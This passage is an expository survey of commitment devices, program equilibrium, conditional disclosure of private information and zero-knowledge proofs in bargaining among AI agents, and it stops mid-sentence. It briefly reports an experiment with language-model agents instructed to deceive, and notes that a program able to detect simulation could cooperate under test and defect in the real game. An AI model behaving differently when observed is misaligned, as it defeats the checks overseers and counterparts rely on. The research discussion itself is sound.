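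One remedy is to have a device create the records. A sensor can number and sign each measurement, so that a missing one leaves a gap in the numbering. The auditor then has to trust the manufacturer, and trust that nobody has bypassed the sensor or staged what it measures. In weapons inspections, who makes the device is also a problem. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes that the inspector make the bubble detectors herself and record how each one scatters laser light, so that she can recognise it later. The weapons' owner can X-ray the detectors and take a random few apart to check that they hide nothing.

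A third party can also vouch for a record. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses notarised transcripts to prove what an online service sent to an AI agent. A notarised request usually takes less than three times as long as an ordinary one. The customer has to trust the notary and the service. Whoever hosts the agent can still withhold results, for example by running it ten times and showing only the most favourable run.

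Random inspections can uncover activity that nobody recorded. If the broker places secret orders on 10 of the year's 250 trading days, an auditor who watches the trading floor on 30 random days has about a 73% chance of being there on at least one of those 10 days. This works only if the auditor can enter every place where the broker trades and the broker doesn't know the inspection dates in advance. For an AI agreement, inspectors would also need a way to find undeclared data centres.

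An auditor can also check two parties' records against each other. The exchange that handles the broker's trades keeps its own list, so an order that appears only there reveals that the broker left it out. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents that buy and sell services each prove facts about their interaction to an outside auditor, such as how many tokens they used. Checking the proofs added less than 4.14% in communication overhead. The system hides the agents' messages from the auditor, but not from each other. Cross-checks fail if both sides want to hide the same transaction, so the auditor has to trust that their interests differ.

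### Rules that are hard to write down

Even with complete and accurate records, the parties have to state the rule exactly. A $10 million cap on each order is easy to express, but a broker could get around it by splitting a $14 million purchase in two. A cap on the daily total would prevent this, but the broker could still spread the purchase over two days or two accounts. Similarly, a limit on the computing power used to train an AI model would need a definition of what counts as one training run.

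A promise to act in good faith is much harder to express, because it depends on what someone knew and intended. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client, which does not translate into equations. A company could have an AI model judge the message and then prove that the committed model approved it. The proof would show that the company ran the model correctly, but the model might have judged badly. The company could also keep rewording a misleading message until the model accepted it.

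An exact rule can help a party cheat. In their marbles paper, Glaser and colleagues discuss inspections that check a warhead for a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Once the two sides agree on the thresholds, the owner knows which substitutions will pass. A vague standard reveals less, but someone both sides trust has to decide whether a party has met it.

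## How can agents that read each other's code disclose private information only on condition?

A party may be willing to share a secret only with a counterpart that has bound itself not to misuse it. People find such conditions hard to check because they can't inspect each other's intentions, but computer programs can at least read each other's code before they act. Game theorists have worked out what self-interested players could achieve if their programs did this. In some games, the players could achieve more than they could with any mediator's advice.

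### Programs that recognise their copies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so each would ignore a mediator who recommended cooperating.

In *Program equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz lets the players submit programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's source code. One possible program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. If only one player submits it, that program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Submitting it is therefore a program equilibrium for the two players, meaning that neither gains by replacing their own program.

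Promises that depend on the other player's action can be circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's, which no pair of prices can satisfy. The paper therefore studies commitment devices, such as programs, contracts or lawyers, that respond to the other player's device rather than to the action it produces. For example, each side in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only if the other side has also hired one.

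They prove that with devices of this kind, the players in any two-player game can reach any average payoffs that some joint distribution over their actions would produce, as long as each gets at least its minmax payoff. Either player may also decline to commit and play the original game.

Suppose two players can each fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Fighting is always better, so no correlated equilibrium gives them more than 2. With commitment devices, each can average 5. Each device names a fair draw for who fights, a random number, and fighting as the fallback. If the devices name the same draw, they combine their random numbers in a jointly controlled lottery to decide who fights, as in Chicken. If they name different draws, both players fight. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only players who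 randomise independently, which could give each of them at most 3 1/8 in this game.

### What private information changes

The choice of a device can itself convey information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies at the first player's home, at the second player's home or at a third place. Each player knows only whether it is at their own home, and both must be at the right place to dig it up. They can't talk, and without devices they find it at most two times in three. With devices, they can always find it. A player who has the treasure at home submits a device that stays there. A player who doesn't submits a device that goes to the other player's home if the other device stays there, and to the third place if it doesn't.

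These players have no reason to mislead each other, but other players do. Forges (2013) showed in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* that when players have private information, the payoffs they can reach must also be incentive compatible. Her devices cannot verify a player's type, so a type that would gain by posing as another can submit the device that the other type would submit. This rules out some agreements that would benefit everyone.

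### Why a strong country refuses inspection

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two countries on the verge of war, a model adapted from Slantchev and Tarar. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 100. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. The winner takes the whole territory, and war costs each side 10. Country 2 wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. Country 2 knows whether it is strong, but country 1 thinks there is only a 1 in 5 chance that it is.

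A strong country 2 expects 70 − 10, or 60, from war, and a weak one expects 20. Country 1 could offer 60, which country 2 would accept whether strong or weak, and keep 40. If country 1 offers 20 instead, it keeps 80 when country 2 is weak and expects 20 from war when country 2 is strong, an average of 68. So country 1 offers 20, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the general condition for this gamble. Let q be the chance that country 2 is strong, and let the p's be the winning chances of a strong and a weak country 2. The c's are the costs of war as a share of the territory's value. Country 1 makes the low offer if

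$$q<\frac{p_S-p_W}{p_S-p_W+c_1+c_2},$$

which is 2/3 with these numbers.

Inspectors could confirm that country 2 is strong, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 knows only that the weak point is in one of two places. If it launched a surprise attack on the right place, it would gain 15 and country 2 would lose 25. If it attacked the wrong place, it would lose 20. Country 1 therefore won't attack on a guess, but it would attack if an inspection revealed the location.

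If a strong country 2 admitted the inspectors, it would get an offer of 60 but then lose 25 in the attack, leaving it with 35. It does better by refusing inspection and fighting for an expected 60. A strong country therefore has a good reason to refuse to prove its strength, even though refusing can look like an admission of weakness.

### Disclosure that depends on the other device

Now suppose country 2 can disclose its secrets on the condition that country 1 is bound never to attack the weak point, and to offer 70 to a strong opponent and 20 to a weak one. A strong country 2 then gets 70 instead of 60, and a weak one still gets 20. Country 1's average rises from 68 to 70, and there is no war. Forges's devices could not support this agreement, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong.

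In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, a device reads the other devices, then chooses its owner's action and decides separately for each other player whether to disclose its owner's type to them. The action may also depend on a public random signal. A player can withhold its type but cannot show a false one.

Their theorem says which payoffs the players can reach. The payoffs must be feasible, which means that some rule for choosing actions from the players' true types produces them. They must also be interim individually rational. "Interim" refers to the stage when each player knows only its own type. Let x be what player j expects at that stage when its type is t. The other players must have a punishment, τ, such that for every type of player j,

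$$x_j(t_j)\;\ge\;\max_{a_j}\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_j\big(t,(a_j,\tau_{-j}(t_{-j}))\big)\,\big|\,t_j\big].$$

The right-hand side is the most that player j can expect if the others punish it and it doesn't know their types. The punishers can use what they know about one another.

To reach a particular set of payoffs, the players all submit an agreed device. If every other device is also the agreed one, it discloses its owner's type to everyone and plays its part in the target outcome. If one player has submitted something else, it discloses only to the remaining players and joins them in the punishment. The proof has three steps:

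1. The devices have the information they need. If everyone uses the agreed device, everyone learns all the types and can play the target outcome. If one player deviates, the others still learn one another's types, which is all that the punishment requires.
2. Deviating doesn't pay. Whatever a deviator does, it faces the punishment, and the inequality says that this gives it no more than the target outcome would.
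3. No other payoffs are possible in equilibrium. Any player can decline to commit and choose its own best action, and the others' devices can see only that it declined. If the inequality failed for some type, a player of that type would do this.

The punishers must not disclose their types to the deviator. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's own version of the peace agreement, country 2's share equals its chance of winning, so it gets 70 if strong and 30 if weak, and country 1 averages 62. If country 1 submits a different device, country 2 fights and country 1 averages 52. But if country 2's device revealed the weak point even after this deviation, country 1 could attack that point and average 67, so it would prefer to deviate. This is why the devices that Peters and Szentes (2012) studied, which disclose unconditionally, support fewer payoffs.

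Incentive compatibility is no longer necessary because players can't lie about their types. A weak country 2 would like the offer of 70, but country 1's device makes that offer only after receiving proof that country 2 is strong. Withholding the proof counts as a deviation.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the possible agreements the players will choose. Country 1's average of 62 is less than the 68 it would get if neither side could make commitments. It accepts only because country 2's device is committed to fighting otherwise. The threat would be empty if a weak country 2 could change its mind. As with the list in Chicken, the players have to agree on a target before they submit anything.

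### Proving strength without revealing the weak point

Conditional disclosure is useful in this example because an inspection reveals both country 2's strength and its weak point. With a zero-knowledge proof, country 2 could demonstrate its strength without revealing anything about the weak point. Inspectors' instruments would record the state of country 2's forces and seal the measurements in a commitment. Country 2 would then prove to country 1 that the sealed data meet an agreed standard of strength.

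DiGiovanni and Clifton note that country 2 wouldn't need conditional disclosure if it could reveal only its strength. Country 1 would offer 60 to a country that proved its strength, and it would have no reason to risk a surprise attack.

| Arrangement | Weak country 2 | Strong country 2 | Country 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 20 | 60, through war | 68 |
| A strong country 2 admits inspectors | 20 | 35 | 75 |
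| Conditional disclosure | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Proof of strength alone | 20 | 60 | 72 |

The proof prevents war without binding anyone to a future action. However, country 1 keeps the whole benefit of peace, because nothing obliges it to offer more than 60. Both countries must also trust the instruments and agree on a definition of strength that a proof can express.

In other cases, a proof would not be enough. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an auction between two firms in which the loser also pays its bid. Suppose each firm's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, firms with values of 80 and 60 keep them secret and bid 32 and 18. With conditional disclosure, the firms could compare their values, and the one with the lower value would bid nothing while the other bid a token amount. A firm with a value of 80 would then expect to gain about 64 instead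 of 32. A zero-knowledge proof could show which firm has the higher value, but the other firm could still outbid the token amount, so the firms also need a binding promise to make the agreed bids.

### How programs can avoid exact matching

The agreed devices in the theorem recognise only exact copies of themselves, so if two developers write programs that behave identically but differ by one space, the programs will punish each other. Peters and Szentes criticised earlier commitment devices for the same limitation.

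One alternative is a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, which cooperates if it finds a proof below a set length and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Duclaux and colleagues put this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

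The programs can also simulate each other, but each simulation could start another without end. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its choice. If ε is 1/20, a chain of simulations between two copies lasts 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each one before it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If the other program always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with it one time in 20. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector's average payoff is then 1.2, below the 3 it could get by cooperating.

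DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this to private information. Their program has to check whether the others disclose their types and whether they play their parts. Each check can start several more, so if each simulation stopped at random independently of the others, some branches might never end. All simulations at the same depth therefore share one random number. When this number falls below ε at two depths in a row, every branch ends.

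With ε at 1/20, this takes 420 levels on average. The number of simulations can multiply at every level, so a practical version would have to store results and reuse them. A cheat can also exploit the occasional unconditional cooperation. If the highest payoff in the game is ū, cheating gains at most

$$\delta=\bar u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right),$$

or about 11% of that payoff. Lowering ε to 1/100 reduces this to 2% but raises the average depth to 10,100 levels.

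The programs must not be able to detect how deep in the chain they are, because a program that could detect a simulation might cooperate there and defect in the real game.

### Which cryptographic tools could do the devices' work

DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that sharing source code can reveal the private information it contains before the other side has disclosed anything. They suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the actions and the types that their devices agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send anything else out, the box would delete its contents. They mention secure multiparty computation as a possible way to build the box.

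The tools from earlier sections could each supply part of what the theorem assumes.

| Assumption in the theorem | Possible tool | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Players choose their devices without seeing the others' | Commitments to the code | A player can refuse to continue |
| Devices can check one another | Zero-knowledge proofs about the sealed code | The players must define the property to prove |
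| Players disclose their types only to suitable devices | Secure multiparty computation on the types | A player can quit after learning its output |
| Everyone sees the same random signal | A coin toss using commitments | A player can quit if it dislikes the result |
| Nobody can show a false type | Signed or inspected records | Someone must trust the source |
| Players carry out the chosen actions | None of these | Players need a separate means of enforcement |

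To generate the shared signal, Kalai and colleagues suggest a coin toss much like Blum's. Each player commits to a bit by publishing a large number that is the product of either two or three primes.

In the war example, both countries would commit to their code. Country 1 would prove that its program never orders an attack on the weak point and makes the agreed offers. A joint computation would then take country 2's certified type as a private input and return only the offer, 70 or 20. Country 1 would learn from the offer whether country 2 was strong, but not where the weak point was. The countries could run different programs, as long as each program had the required properties.

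Proving such properties is easiest if the developer writes the program with the proof in mind. Canetti and colleagues' hidden-rule protocol similarly requires the designer to supply a proof that the rule is incentive compatible. Proofs are much harder to find for the behaviour of a large neural network, whose commitments may not appear in any identifiable part of its code. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that independently trained agents may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that the implementations may be incompatible.

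### A proof about code does not make the code run

Suppose country 1 commits to a program and proves that the program never attacks. It can't later claim to have committed to a different program, but it can leave that program switched off and order an attack by telephone. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise this as an obstacle, because a player has to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour. *Conditional Recall* (2025) also notes that owners may change their code after an inspection, and that some code is impossible to inspect in full.

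Some actions, such as payments, bids and offers, need someone else's acceptance, so the other side can demand a proof with each one. For example, a smart contract could reject any payment order without a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program produced it. The owner could then move the money only by running that program.

A player can launch a surprise attack or leak a secret without anyone's acceptance. A missing proof might reveal the breach afterwards, but by then the damage would be done. It is therefore safer to keep a dangerous secret inside a joint computation than to disclose it to a counterpart whose code forbids misuse. Secure hardware can also attest to which program it is running, but the players then have to trust the hardware.

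### Experiments with language models

Language models can now read and write strategic programs, so some of these ideas can be tested. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models could understand 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had no comments or informative class names. It still scored 84% when variable and function names were also meaningless.

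Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread through a population, both the cooperative and the deceptive agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, in which agents collect coins on a grid, those told only to maximise their payoff took over. After the first round, the programs relied less on reading the opponent's code, as the agents learned from earlier results instead.

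A language model can also interpret a strategy written in ordinary language. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' code, while *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses no code. In Glass's game, one player sees another's written strategy, then either splits 60 equally with them or keeps it all. A language model reads both strategies and decides what the first player would do.

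Of nine strategies, the one that shares only with those that would share with it scored highest. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. Two other models judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with the first model on 79 and 78 of them. This suggests that models can recognise similar strategies in different words, which exact matching can't do. But agents give up little by cooperating in this game, because Glass values money on a scale where each extra unit matters less, so receiving one share makes up for giving about five.

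If two players both use the winning strategy, the rule is equally consistent with sharing and taking. The judge chose sharing, and Glass attributes that choice to the judge rather than to the strategies. The judge makes every decision, so no player can publish one strategy and follow another.

Neither Glass nor Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the players private types to protect. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) did include hidden information, using card games with betting. Language models wrote complete strategy programs, and other models played against these programs on the same deals, with and without seeing the strategy. Seeing it raised the models' average margin by 0.72 chips per game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). In five games where the best reply was known, GPT-5.4 came close to it when it could read the program and did less well when it couldn't.

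The result shows how much one-sided transparency can hurt the transparent player when one player's gain is the other's loss. It does not test conditional disclosure, because the programs could not inspect their opponents or reveal their cards in return for a commitment.

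## Does the power to prove selected facts protect useful ignorance or destroy it?

Some bargains are possible only while the parties don't know something. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will give one of two agents 100 and the other nothing. Each agent's utility is the square root of its wealth, so the first few units matter more to it than the last few. If each keeps whatever it gets, its expected utility is half of √100, or 5. If they agree today to share equally, each is sure to get 50, which gives it a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

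If they learn the result before they sign, the lucky agent refuses to share, because sharing would lower its utility from 10 to 7.07. Both agents are therefore better off beforehand if neither can find out early, and in this sense their ignorance is useful. Without sharing, each has an expected utility of 5, the same as from a certain 25, so each would pay up to 25 of its 50 to keep the result secret until they have signed.

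Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, reached the same conclusion about markets. Traders who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they trade, because early news adds a risk to their wealth that they can no longer insure against. The news does not do this harm if it arrives after they have traded. It can also do some good if people use it to produce more, for example by planting a crop that suits the coming weather.

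One agent may still want to look at the result in secret. If agent 1 knows the result and agent 2 suspects nothing, agent 1 shares only when it has lost. Its expected utility rises from 7.07 to 8.54, while agent 2's falls to 3.54, less than it would get without any agreement. Each agent therefore needs some assurance that the other hasn't looked.

### The case for proving only what the bargain needs

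The argument that cryptography protects useful ignorance has three premises:

1. A bargain depends on a few facts, such as whether the other side can pay and whether it will follow an agreed rule.
2. The parties can state those facts exactly and prove them in zero knowledge.
3. Such proofs reveal nothing else.

If all three hold, the parties can check what they need and remain ignorant of the rest. *OreProof* (2026), which describes a system for tracing critical minerals, says that zero-knowledge proofs let a company make its claims easier to verify without giving up confidentiality, as it would in a conventional design. The paper says this only of the statements its system can prove and a particular kind of attacker.

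*zk-X509* (2026) applies the idea to digital certificates that people already have. The owner of a certificate can prove that it is valid without revealing anything in it, or can disclose only one field, such as a country. Because there are only about 200 country codes, anyone could work out the country from an ordinary hash by hashing every code. The system prevents this by adding to the hash's input a value that only the owner can compute.

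The first premise requires choosing carefully which facts to prove. In the coin-toss pool, an agent that proved it could pay its partner 50 would reveal that it had won. The agents only need to know that their two holdings will add up to 100, which is true whoever wins.

The third premise is about what a single proof reveals. It doesn't settle which proofs the parties will end up giving, which is the subject of the main objection to the argument.

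### How silence becomes bad news

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces the objection to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. One party has evidence that it can withhold but not falsify. If good news is easy to prove, the other party will assume that anyone who stays silent has none. Those with the best news therefore prove it, which makes the news of those still silent worse on average. Those with the next best news then have a reason to prove theirs, and so on until only those with the worst news are silent. Economists call this unravelling.

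In the coin-toss pool, if both agents can learn the result and prove it, the winner proves that it won, so an agent that offers no proof must have lost. But knowing the result is enough to ruin this bargain, because the winner can refuse to sign without proving anything.

Proofs cause a separate harm when agents know only their odds. Suppose thousands of agents each face a separate draw for 100 or nothing. A third have a 60% chance of winning, a third 50% and a third 40%, and each knows its own chance. If they all pool their winnings, each receives 50. An agent with a 60% chance has an expected utility of 6 alone and 7.07 in the pool, so it joins even though it knows its odds are better than average.

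Once agents can prove their odds at no cost, those with a 60% chance can form a separate pool that pays them 60.

| Who remains in the common pool | What it pays each member |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 |
| Agents with 50% and 40% chances | 45 |
| Agents with 40% chances | 40 |

After the first group leaves, those with a 50% chance can get 50 by proving their odds, so they leave too. The agents with the worst odds lose a fifth of their income. The expected utility of an agent that doesn't yet know its odds falls only slightly, from 7.07 to 7.05. In the coin-toss pool, where the news fully reveals the outcome, it falls to 5.

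The ability to prove vague claims in zero knowledge doesn't prevent unravelling. The classical model already lets a party state any range of possibilities that includes the truth, such as "my chance is at least 50%". Unravelling still happens in that model because a party with a 60% chance gains by being more precise.

### Which exceptions survive cheap proofs?

Unravelling can stop early if proofs are expensive. If a proof costs 16, an agent with a 60% chance would keep only 44 after leaving the pool, so nobody leaves. If it costs 1, the pool unravels completely. Zero-knowledge proofs of simple facts make an early stop less likely, since Gopalakrishna's system could prove that a number lay within a range in about 6 milliseconds. Getting a trusted source to certify the number may still be expensive.

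It can also stop if some parties have no evidence. Suppose half the agents in each group can't prove their odds, and nobody can tell who they are. Agents with good odds and evidence still leave the silent group, but those with good odds and no evidence stay. Each silent agent gets 47.5, so one with a 40% chance gets 7.5 more than if everyone had evidence.

Cryptography can preserve this doubt or remove it. In *zk-X509*, a verifier can't tell whether an undisclosed field is empty or the owner has chosen not to show it. But suppose agents without evidence could prove that they had none. Their average is 50, so they would leave the silent group and form their own pool, and only agents hiding a 40% chance would remain. A system that protects doubt must therefore not let people prove that a field is empty. The doubt also disappears if everyone is known to have the same credential.

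A third reason for silence is that the evidence would also reveal something harmful, as in the war example, where an inspection would expose a weak point. Zero-knowledge proofs largely remove this reason, because a party can prove the favorable fact without revealing the rest. A party that once had a good reason to refuse inspection then looks as if it has something to hide if it stays silent. The reason still holds when the statement itself is the secret. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) gives the example of an inventor who proves that an invention contains a process with a certain property. The proof hides the process, but knowing that such a process exists may be valuable to a competitor.

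Unravelling can also fail when the receiver has few actions to choose from, as Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*. Suppose a buyer can only accept or reject items at a fixed price of 45, and their average value is 50. The buyer accepts without proof, so the seller of an item worth 60 gains nothing by proving its value. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't change this. Parties who want to protect ignorance can therefore agree on a fixed price or a standard contract instead of terms that vary with the evidence.

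People can also safely stay silent when the receiver would take the whole benefit of full disclosure. If a buyer proves exactly what an item is worth to him, for example, the seller will charge him that much. Ali and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, voluntary disclosure can then lead to almost any result that someone could achieve by designing the flow of information in advance.

Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the item costs the seller nothing. Without disclosure, the seller does best to charge 50. Now suppose a buyer whose value is below 50 can prove it. The seller charges 25 after seeing this proof and 50 otherwise. This limited power to prove helps both sides, raising the buyer's average gain from 12.5 to about 15.6 and the seller's average revenue from 25 to about 31. But Ali and colleagues also find equilibria in insurance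 markets that leave customers worse off than if they could disclose nothing, so the outcome depends on which equilibrium the parties expect.

### Binding oneself to a short list of statements

The agents in the large pool could agree on what anyone may prove, but they would have to do so before learning their odds, because those with a 60% chance would object afterwards. For example, the issuer of their credentials could sign only a few permitted statements, such as "this agent meets the minimum standard for membership". An agent then couldn't prove its exact odds, so its silence about them would reveal nothing.

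*zk-X509* lets the owner of a certificate choose which fields to disclose in each proof. This gives the owner more control, but a verifier can always ask for another field and draw conclusions from a refusal.

The list also has to be short. Learning whether a number is above a given threshold reveals just one bit, but a verifier who can choose the thresholds needs only seven answers to identify a whole number between 0 and 127.

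A list fails if the party can collect other evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public test but may run others privately and show only the results it likes. In the paper's example, the sender's payoff is the number the receiver chooses. The receiver chooses 2 if it thinks the state is equally likely to be good or bad, and 3 if it is sure the state is good.

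Suppose the public test leaves the receiver at even odds. The sender could run a second test that settles the question and disclose the result only if it is good. If the receiver suspected nothing, the sender would average 2.5 instead of 2. But a receiver who knows the sender could do this becomes suspicious when the sender shows nothing more. Dai and colleagues prove that if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many further tests the sender can run, the sender may do worse in every equilibrium than if it could rule out further tests. If the receiver knows the exact number, the sender can make all its remaining tests uninformative and disclose every result.

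Drug companies have this problem because they can run further trials after their registered ones. Even a legal duty to report results may not remove the doubt. Dai and colleagues cite a count in which only 40.9% of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

The law can also restrict the party that receives the evidence. In 2008, the US Congress prohibited health insurers from basing their contracts on genetic test results. Customers can still prove that they have good genes, but they gain nothing from an insurer that obeys the law. The ban works however easy the proofs are to produce, provided that someone can detect insurers who break it.

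### Proofs for one verifier only

A party may be willing to prove something to one other party but not to everyone. In 1996, Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo described proofs that convince only a named verifier. To convince Bob, Alice proves that either her statement is true or she knows Bob's secret key. She can use the same procedure that the seller in the hidden-price auction used to prove that she knew one of two logarithms without revealing which.

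Bob knows that he hasn't given Alice his key, so he concludes that her statement is true. If he passes the proof on, nobody else has a reason to believe it, because Bob could have made it with his own key. An applicant could therefore prove something to an insurer without giving the insurer a proof that would convince an employer.

This limits how far evidence spreads, but it doesn't stop unravelling. Bob can still act on what he learns, and the employer can demand a proof of its own.

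### Sealing information from its own holder

An agent that can't read a fact can't be pressured into proving it, because only someone who knows a secret can give a proof of knowledge of it.

The two agents in the coin-toss pool could have the result split into random shares as soon as it exists, one for each agent. They could then use a joint computation to check that their holdings add up to 100, sign the agreement, and combine their shares only after signing. Either agent could keep the result hidden until then by withholding its share. But whoever records the result would have to split it without keeping a copy.

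The alternative is not to collect the information, which has its own drawbacks. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Strategic Information Asceticism*, analyse decision makers who forgo valuable information because others might obtain it through monitoring, leaks or compulsory disclosure. They cite Apple, which tightly limited outside testing before it launched the first iPhone. This kept the phone a surprise, but its quality suffered. Sealing the test results from everyone, including Apple, would have kept the secret but not improved the phone. Sealing is therefore useful only if a computation can use the data without anyone reading it.

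Laboratory experiments suggest that people can understand why they might benefit from staying ignorant. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) paired subjects and showed each pair two games. Each subject chose whether to find out, for free, which game they were playing, and the other player learned of this choice before play began. Subjects recognised that staying ignorant could make the other player more cooperative, and their choices were consistent with theoretical predictions for rational players.

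People may need practice before they choose useful ignorance. In *Do people make strategic commitments?*, Poulsen and Roos (2010) used a game in which two players claim shares of a sum and get them only if the claims add up to no more than the sum. Suppose the sum is 10. If the second player sees that the first has claimed 9, the second does best to claim 1. If the second player has committed not to look, the first risks getting nothing by claiming 9. Subjects learned to avoid the information, but only after substantial time.

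In both experiments, ignorance helped because the other player knew about it. In *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, Taneva and Wiseman (2022) consider how this affects the design of information for players who may publicly refuse to look at it. If the players are computer programs, encryption could make such a refusal checkable, provided the other side can confirm that the refusing program never had the key.

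### Acting on advice that nobody can read

In Chicken, a mediator's advice works only if neither player sees the other's. Hubáček and Park (2014), in *Cryptographically Blinded Games*, go further and hide each player's advice from that player as well. Their method has three steps:

1. The players use secure multiparty computation to draw a combination of actions. Each player receives its own action in encrypted form and can't decrypt it.
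2. Each player submits an encrypted action. It can pass on the one it received or encrypt another of its own choice.
3. A limited mediator turns the submitted actions into real ones. Everyone can check what it does, and its output doesn't affect the players' choices.

A player can't follow the advice when it is favourable and ignore it when it isn't, because it can't tell which is which. It has to decide whether to trust the draw as a whole. The draw therefore only has to be a coarse correlated equilibrium, the concept from the first section in which players hand over their moves before they see any advice. If α is the distribution of the draw, s is a combination of actions and s₋ᵢ is the other players' part of it, every player i and every alternative action b must satisfy

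$$\sum_{s}\alpha(s)\,u_i(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s}\alpha(s)\,u_i(b,s_{-i}).$$

Here the inequality only has to hold on average over all recommendations, whereas in an ordinary correlated equilibrium a similar inequality has to hold for each recommendation separately.

The game in *Nash versus coarse correlation* (Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta, 2020) can serve as an example. It is the three-action game from the first section, with the highest payoff reduced from 7 to 5.

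| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

The only correlated equilibrium is still (Top, Left), which gives each player 3. If the players instead draw (Middle, Centre) or (Bottom, Right) with equal probability, each gets 3 1/2 on average. As in the original game, a first player who could read its advice would replace Bottom with Top. A first player who can't read the advice expects 2 1/2 from always choosing Top or always choosing Middle, and 1 from always choosing Bottom, so it does better to pass on the encrypted action. The same is true of the second player.

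Hubáček and Park prove that, under computational assumptions, the players can in this way reach the payoffs of any coarse correlated equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the extended game. Conversely, every computational Nash equilibrium of the extended game corresponds to a coarse correlated equilibrium of the original. Hubáček and Park need no computational assumptions when there are four or more players with private channels between each pair.

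The players don't need a binding contract, but their actions must pass through the encrypted channel. This could work for bids or trading orders that a computer carries out, but not if a player could wait for the decrypted orders and then act by hand. Anyone who could decrypt the advice early could also destroy the players' ignorance.

Coarse correlated equilibrium also describes players who delegate their decisions to an intermediary that can't punish those who stay out. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) give platforms and cartels as examples, and characterise the games in which such delegation has only one possible outcome. In those games, blinding can't raise anyone's payoff.

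People may be reluctant to take part even when they stand to gain. Georgalos and colleagues asked pairs of subjects whether they would let a computer pick one of three equally likely outcomes for them: (Top, Left) and the two outcomes in the draw above. This pays an average of 3 1/3. Both players accepted in only 31 of 480 cases (6.5%), and both refused in 63.5%. When subjects decided alone, they chose a lottery with the same three payoffs over a certain 3.

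Georgalos and colleagues suggest that subjects disliked unequal results or feared that their partner would refuse. A player that accepts when its partner refuses averages only 1 2/3 if the partner plays its part of (Top, Left). Blinding doesn't remove this risk, because the partner can still submit an encrypted action of its own.

### What the result gives away

Secure multiparty computation hides the players' inputs except for what they can infer from the result and their own inputs. A sum of three parties' numbers can leave each party unsure of the other two numbers, but a sum of two lets each party work out the other's. If two firms learn that their combined costs are 65, the firm with costs of 40 can subtract them to find that the other's are 25.

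This leak depends on each firm knowing its own number. In the sealed coin-toss pool, neither agent knows what it will receive, so neither can use a total of 100 to work out who won.

The firms can also reveal less by computing only whether the total is at least 60. The first firm then learns only whether the second's costs are at least 20. But if it can repeat the computation with different thresholds, it can narrow the figure down, as a verifier could with repeated proofs. The firms therefore have to limit both which questions they ask and how many.

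If they need an approximate total, they can have the computation add random noise before it announces the result. The usual standard is differential privacy. Let x and x′ be two sets of inputs that differ in one firm's number by no more than an agreed amount. For every possible result s, the computation M must satisfy

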